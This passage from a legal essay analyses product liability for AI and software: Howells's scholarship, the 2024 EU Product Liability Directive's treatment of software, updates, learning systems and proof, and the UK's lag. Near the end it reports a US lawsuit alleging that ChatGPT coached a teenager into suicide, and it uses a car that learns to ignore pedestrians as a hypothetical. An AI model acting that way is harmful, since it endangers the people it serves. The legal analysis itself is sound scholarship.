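The problem of several possible defendants is especially acute in hospitals. A system that reads scans may miss a tumour because of its design, its training data or the way the hospital set it up, and a doctor may then rely on the result. Fotheringham and Smith argue in *Accidental injustice* that under negligence law in England and Wales, clinicians would probably bear sole liability for harm caused by software defects, even though the software contributes to the decision.

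According to the abstract of *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context*, Devenney and Howells (2025) consider negligence, existing product liability law, the EU's revised version of that law and a proposed system of strict liability for high-risk AI. After weighing negligence against strict liability, they prefer strict liability for all products. They end with a plea to consider network liability or an "even more ambitious insurance-based solution".

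A patient whose tumour was missed would fare differently under each of these options. In negligence, the patient must prove that someone fell below a reasonable standard, and a doctor who reasonably trusted a well-tested system may not have done so. Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the patient must still show that the system was defective. One missed tumour does not prove that, because even a system that outperforms radiologists will miss some. Network liability would help a patient who cannot tell whether the developer, the data supplier or the hospital was responsible. An insurance scheme could pay the patient without identifying anyone at fault, depending on what it required the patient to prove.

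A special regime for high-risk AI needs a list of high-risk systems. Diagnostic software might well be on it, but many consumer products would not be. In *AI and Consumers*, the introduction to a handbook he helped edit, Howells noted that consumer applications were not on the high-risk register, although a self-driving car or an AI-equipped toy could become lethal. A rule for all products does not need such a list.

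The 2025 article also criticises the UK's slow progress. In 2021 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, considered a project on product liability and emerging technology but decided that the time was not right. The government later said only that it might extend the definition of a product to software and take AI into account when assessing defects. Devenney and Howells describe the UK as "hamstrung by Brexit" and lacking a real vision for its consumer law.

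### How Howells's position changed

In 2019 Howells thought courts could apply most of the 1985 Directive to AI unchanged, with some clarification about software, though he admitted his interpretations might be "over optimistic". The main exception was platforms, for which he was willing to consider new rules. He criticised lawyers who exaggerate the effects of technology, remarking that "Nobody gets famous by saying things are not going to change much", and recalled how much lawyers had written about the millennium bug before almost nothing happened.

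By 2022 Howells and Twigg-Flesner argued that the traditional forms of liability were insufficient for connected AI systems. This was a smaller change than it seems, because the 3D-printing paper had proposed network liability before his 2019 article. But that paper used it mainly to cover cases where hobbyists might not be liable or able to pay. The 2022 chapter applied the idea to systems built by professional companies, where it is hard to tell which one is responsible.

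Howells was more hesitant in *AI and Consumers*. He admitted to a heightened "imposter status paranoia" when writing about AI and listed a dozen areas of uncertainty, including what AI can do, how far existing rules can adapt and what harm the law should compensate. He now thought it obvious that consumer law might need "at least some changes", and noted the debate over whether a compensation fund was necessary. But he warned against regulating too quickly and thought that existing legal tools might eventually prove sufficient. In his article with Devenney, he was more critical of the existing rules, though the two asked lawmakers only to consider network liability or insurance.

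## What the 2024 EU Directive did with software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settled the main question in Howells's favour. It defines a product as all movables, and adds that this "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". Parliament voted for the text in March 2024 and the Council in October, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive will still govern older products, so courts may be applying it well into the 2030s. Someone injured in 2030 by an app released in 2025 will still have to argue about whether the app is a "movable".

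### What counts as a product

The 2024 Directive does not define software. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts but are not rules, give examples such as operating systems, apps and AI systems. Recital 13 makes software a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription. This removes the distinction between disks and downloads that annoyed Bradgate. Developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers if they supply the software commercially, even if they charge nothing for it.

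The Directive treats design files as Howells and his co-authors wanted. It covers any file that lets a machine make a physical object automatically, and a recital gives a defective CAD file as an example. In the earlier case of the handlebar clamp, the friend and the pedestrian could therefore claim against the company that sold the design. The student who sold her widget file for five dollars would probably be liable too. The Directive applies only to commercial activity, which it does not define, but a recital on open-source software treats charging a price as commercial. That is close to the rule Howells preferred for hobbyists who ask for money.

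Under the Directive, information is not a product, and neither is the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", meaning the text that programmers write. The recital covers software because it can cause damage when it runs, so it makes sense to leave out code published only to be read.

Howells would also have excluded software that only informs, but the Directive contains no such exclusion. The European Law Institute gives the example of an app that examines a photograph of a user's skin and wrongly tells her that a cancer is nothing to worry about. The app only gives advice, which she can accept or ignore, yet the Institute would treat it as a product. On that reading, the Directive goes further than Howells proposed.

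The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they take users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a volunteer's code into its own product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteer is not. This partly answers ECIPE's complaint that developers cannot know how others will use their work.

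The Directive also gives small software firms some relief. A manufacturer that uses their code may agree by contract not to reclaim from them the compensation it pays to victims. Victims can still sue either company. ECIPE wanted businesses to divide liability by contract, and the Directive lets them do so to this extent.

Services remain outside the Directive unless a product depends on them. A "related service" is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. It counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. Internet access does not count, although a product that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may itself be defective.

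### Learning and updates after sale

Recital 32 of the 2024 Directive is almost the same as Howells's position on the car that learns to ignore pedestrians. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The binding article, however, only lists the ability to keep learning among the circumstances that a court must consider. Like Howells's argument, the Directive therefore leaves room for a court either to hold the manufacturer liable for anything harmful the car learns or to ask whether the public was entitled to expect a safeguard against this particular habit.

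The car manufacturer does lose its other main argument, that the defect arose after sale. The Directive generally keeps this defence but removes it where the defect is due to software, a related service or a lack of safety updates, all within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can still supply updates, directly or through another firm, as most makers of automated cars will be able to do.

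Howells suggested in 2019 that lawmakers might need to cover what producers do after sale. The Directive does so indirectly. It imposes no duty to issue updates, but a carmaker that waits, for example, six months to correct a dangerous fault cannot escape liability by showing that the car was safe when new.

Bystanders may still suffer from an owner's failure to install an update, because a recital in the Directive excuses the manufacturer when installation is beyond its control. If hackers find a new way into a car and the owner never installs the manufacturer's patch, an injured pedestrian could lose her claim against the manufacturer, unless the car was already defective.

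Updates and learning can also affect how long liability lasts. The usual limit is still ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year period, and under a recital, an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases the danger and the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A manufacturer that failed to anticipate what its car might learn could therefore remain liable for longer than one that anticipated it.

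### Help with proof

The burden of proof stays with the injured person, but the 2024 Directive lightens it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use (a recital gives the example of an exploding glass bottle). If the defect is established and typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court must also presume the causal link.

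A further presumption is meant for cases involving complicated technology. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. She can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

How much this last presumption helps will vary by country. The recital addresses national laws that require a high degree of probability. Irish courts already ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the presumption may add little there. It also does not establish how much safety people are entitled to expect, and the patient with the missed tumour may still face that question after obtaining every record of the scan.

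### Where the Directive stops short of Howells

Howells wanted to abolish the development risks defence, but the 2024 Directive keeps it. The defence still depends on whether the most advanced accessible knowledge could have revealed the defect, but that now includes knowledge that becomes available after release, while the manufacturer still controls the product. This helps later victims more than the first one, because once reports show that cars are learning to ignore pedestrians, the manufacturer can hardly call the problem undiscoverable.

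The drafting is open to some argument because the defence refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control. A manufacturer might claim that it can choose whichever time suits it. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which favours the victim.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for learning systems, as Izquierdo Grau wanted, but could not remove it for all products, as Howells wanted.

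The Directive does not adopt network liability either, though it takes a few steps towards it. In the earlier boiler example, if the controller's maker authorised the app and the data service, it is liable for defects in both, and the guest can sue it for the full amount. She can also sue the maker of the defective component. But if the householder found an unrelated app that happened to work with the controller, the controller's maker is not responsible for it. The guest must then show which product was defective, which she would not have to do under network liability, though the presumptions may help her.

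The Directive exposes online platforms to less liability than Howells would have liked. A platform that acts merely as an intermediary is liable only if it gives the average consumer the impression that it, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product. Even then it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

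The Directive also preserves the gap Howells noticed in the case of the burning burglar alarm. The owner still could not recover the alarm's value.

Member states may not fill such gaps by making the same liability stricter, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are more or less demanding than its own. They may, however, set up compensation funds, "preferably not funded by public revenue", for cases where nobody is liable or the liable parties have become insolvent. A fund financed by the surcharge on 3D printers that Howells and his co-authors suggested would meet that preference.

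### Chatbots and social media

The hardest dispute over scope concerns the boundary between software and services. The Directive covers "software as a service", meaning a program that customers use over the internet, but not an ordinary service that a business provides using software. The EU Court has not yet said how to distinguish the two.

The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing products from services by asking who is using the software. A person who buys a car uses it, whereas a taxi passenger buys a journey and the taxi company uses the car. The Institute would look at who chose the software for the task, who decides when it runs, who enters the data and who is the first to check the result. By these criteria, a companion chatbot is a product because its customer does all four. A restaurant-rating website that uses a chatbot in the background provides a service.

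These criteria suit a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they are harder to apply to an AI agent that works for hours on a single instruction. The customer chose the agent and set the task, but most of the later inputs come from the agent's own earlier steps, and perhaps nobody checks the result before it takes effect.

Social media raises a different difficulty because users decide when to open the app, but the company chooses the system that selects their posts. The Institute accepts that this selection may be part of a service and offers two other ways to bring it within the Directive. The first relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case in which a hospital used a defective fluid made by another hospital run by the same authority. The Court held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation even though it had never sold it. By analogy, a platform that wrote its own selection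 system could be liable as its manufacturer. The second treats the app as the product and the feed as a related service. The Institute concedes that this second approach may be "too far-fetched", and that the Court might also refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software so closely tied to a service.

The question will probably reach European courts because similar claims are already common in the United States. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms and their failure to warn users. In another, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

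European claimants would face further obstacles even if they persuaded a court that the system is a product. The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, which excludes ordinary distress. It also excludes purely financial loss, such as money lost through flawed investment software. Where a person acted on a system's output, whether the defect legally caused the harm depends on national law, which varies considerably between countries.

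### How far Howells influenced the reform

The process began in 2016, when the Commission announced an evaluation of the 1985 Directive. In *Product liability and digital products*, Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett (2017) answered the Commission's questions by arguing that courts could reasonably interpret the existing text to cover software. The EU changed the text instead, but recital 13 describes the change as a clarification, which is at least consistent with their reading.

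Others were soon pressing for reform. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied its proposal, refers to a White Paper on AI, a report on liability for AI and robotics, and the work of an expert group on new technologies. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *Product liability 2.0* (2020) that the 1985 rules no longer suited digital goods. Agreement between Howells and the final text is therefore weak evidence that he influenced it. The exclusion of information is a good example, because the EU Court had reached a similar result in the horseradish case without needing his theory.

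The most plausible way for Howells's ideas to have reached the Directive is through his co-authors. Twigg-Flesner prepared the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021), which the Institute's Council adopted. A year later, he and six others, including Piotr Machnikowski, wrote the Institute's response to the Commission's consultation. Machnikowski had written a commentary on the 1985 Directive with Howells and six others, according to a footnote in Wagner's *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024).

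In that response, *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) argued that it would be inconsistent to recognise software as a component but not as a product in its own right. They cited the commentary for the view that the 1985 Directive might already cover digital content, but called this "at least a debatable point". They also cited Howells's work on 3D printing to show that hobbyists blur the line between private and professional activity. This supported their proposal to stop limiting compensation to property intended and used for private purposes. Under the 2024 Directive, people can be compensated for damage to property they use both privately and professionally. Howells's work therefore has a documented link to a change in the law, but the link is slight and concerns damaged property, not the status of software.

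It is also uncertain how much the Institute influenced the Directive. The Institute has since written that its work "visibly inspired and informed" both the proposal and the final text, but it was assessing its own importance. The Directive's wording offers some support for this claim. Koch and colleagues recommended borrowing a phrase from EU sales law about digital elements without which goods cannot perform their functions, and the Directive's definition of a related service closely follows that phrase. But the Commission could have taken the phrase directly from the sales law.

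Legislators also departed from some of the group's advice. In its response, the group opposed making manufacturers liable for the regular supply of data such as maps, but the Directive counts live traffic data as a related service. The group also proposed that, if contracts linked the producers of several connected devices, a victim should only have to prove that the combination was defective, and all the producers could then be liable together. This proposal was the closest the Institute's advice came to Howells's network liability, and the Directive does not include it.

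### National laws and the UK

Member states must bring their laws into line with the Directive by 9 December 2026. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline cannot sue a developer directly under the new rules. National courts would have to interpret their existing law, as far as possible, consistently with the Directive.

The Commission had proposed a companion AI Liability Directive to harmonise rules on the disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, as the European Law Institute notes. The withdrawal matters most for harms that the 2024 Directive does not cover. For instance, a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system cannot claim under the 2024 Directive for the discrimination itself and must rely on other laws, which vary between countries.

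The UK has left the EU and does not have to follow the 2024 Directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 keeps its old definition of a product and its own version of the development risks defence, though the Law Commission is now reviewing the Act. Until Parliament changes it, the rights of people injured by the same faulty app could depend on where they are injured. If the app makes a boiler explode, a guest injured in Dublin will be able to claim against the developer without proving carelessness once Ireland has implemented the Directive, whereas a guest injured in Manchester will first have to persuade a court that a download counts as goods.
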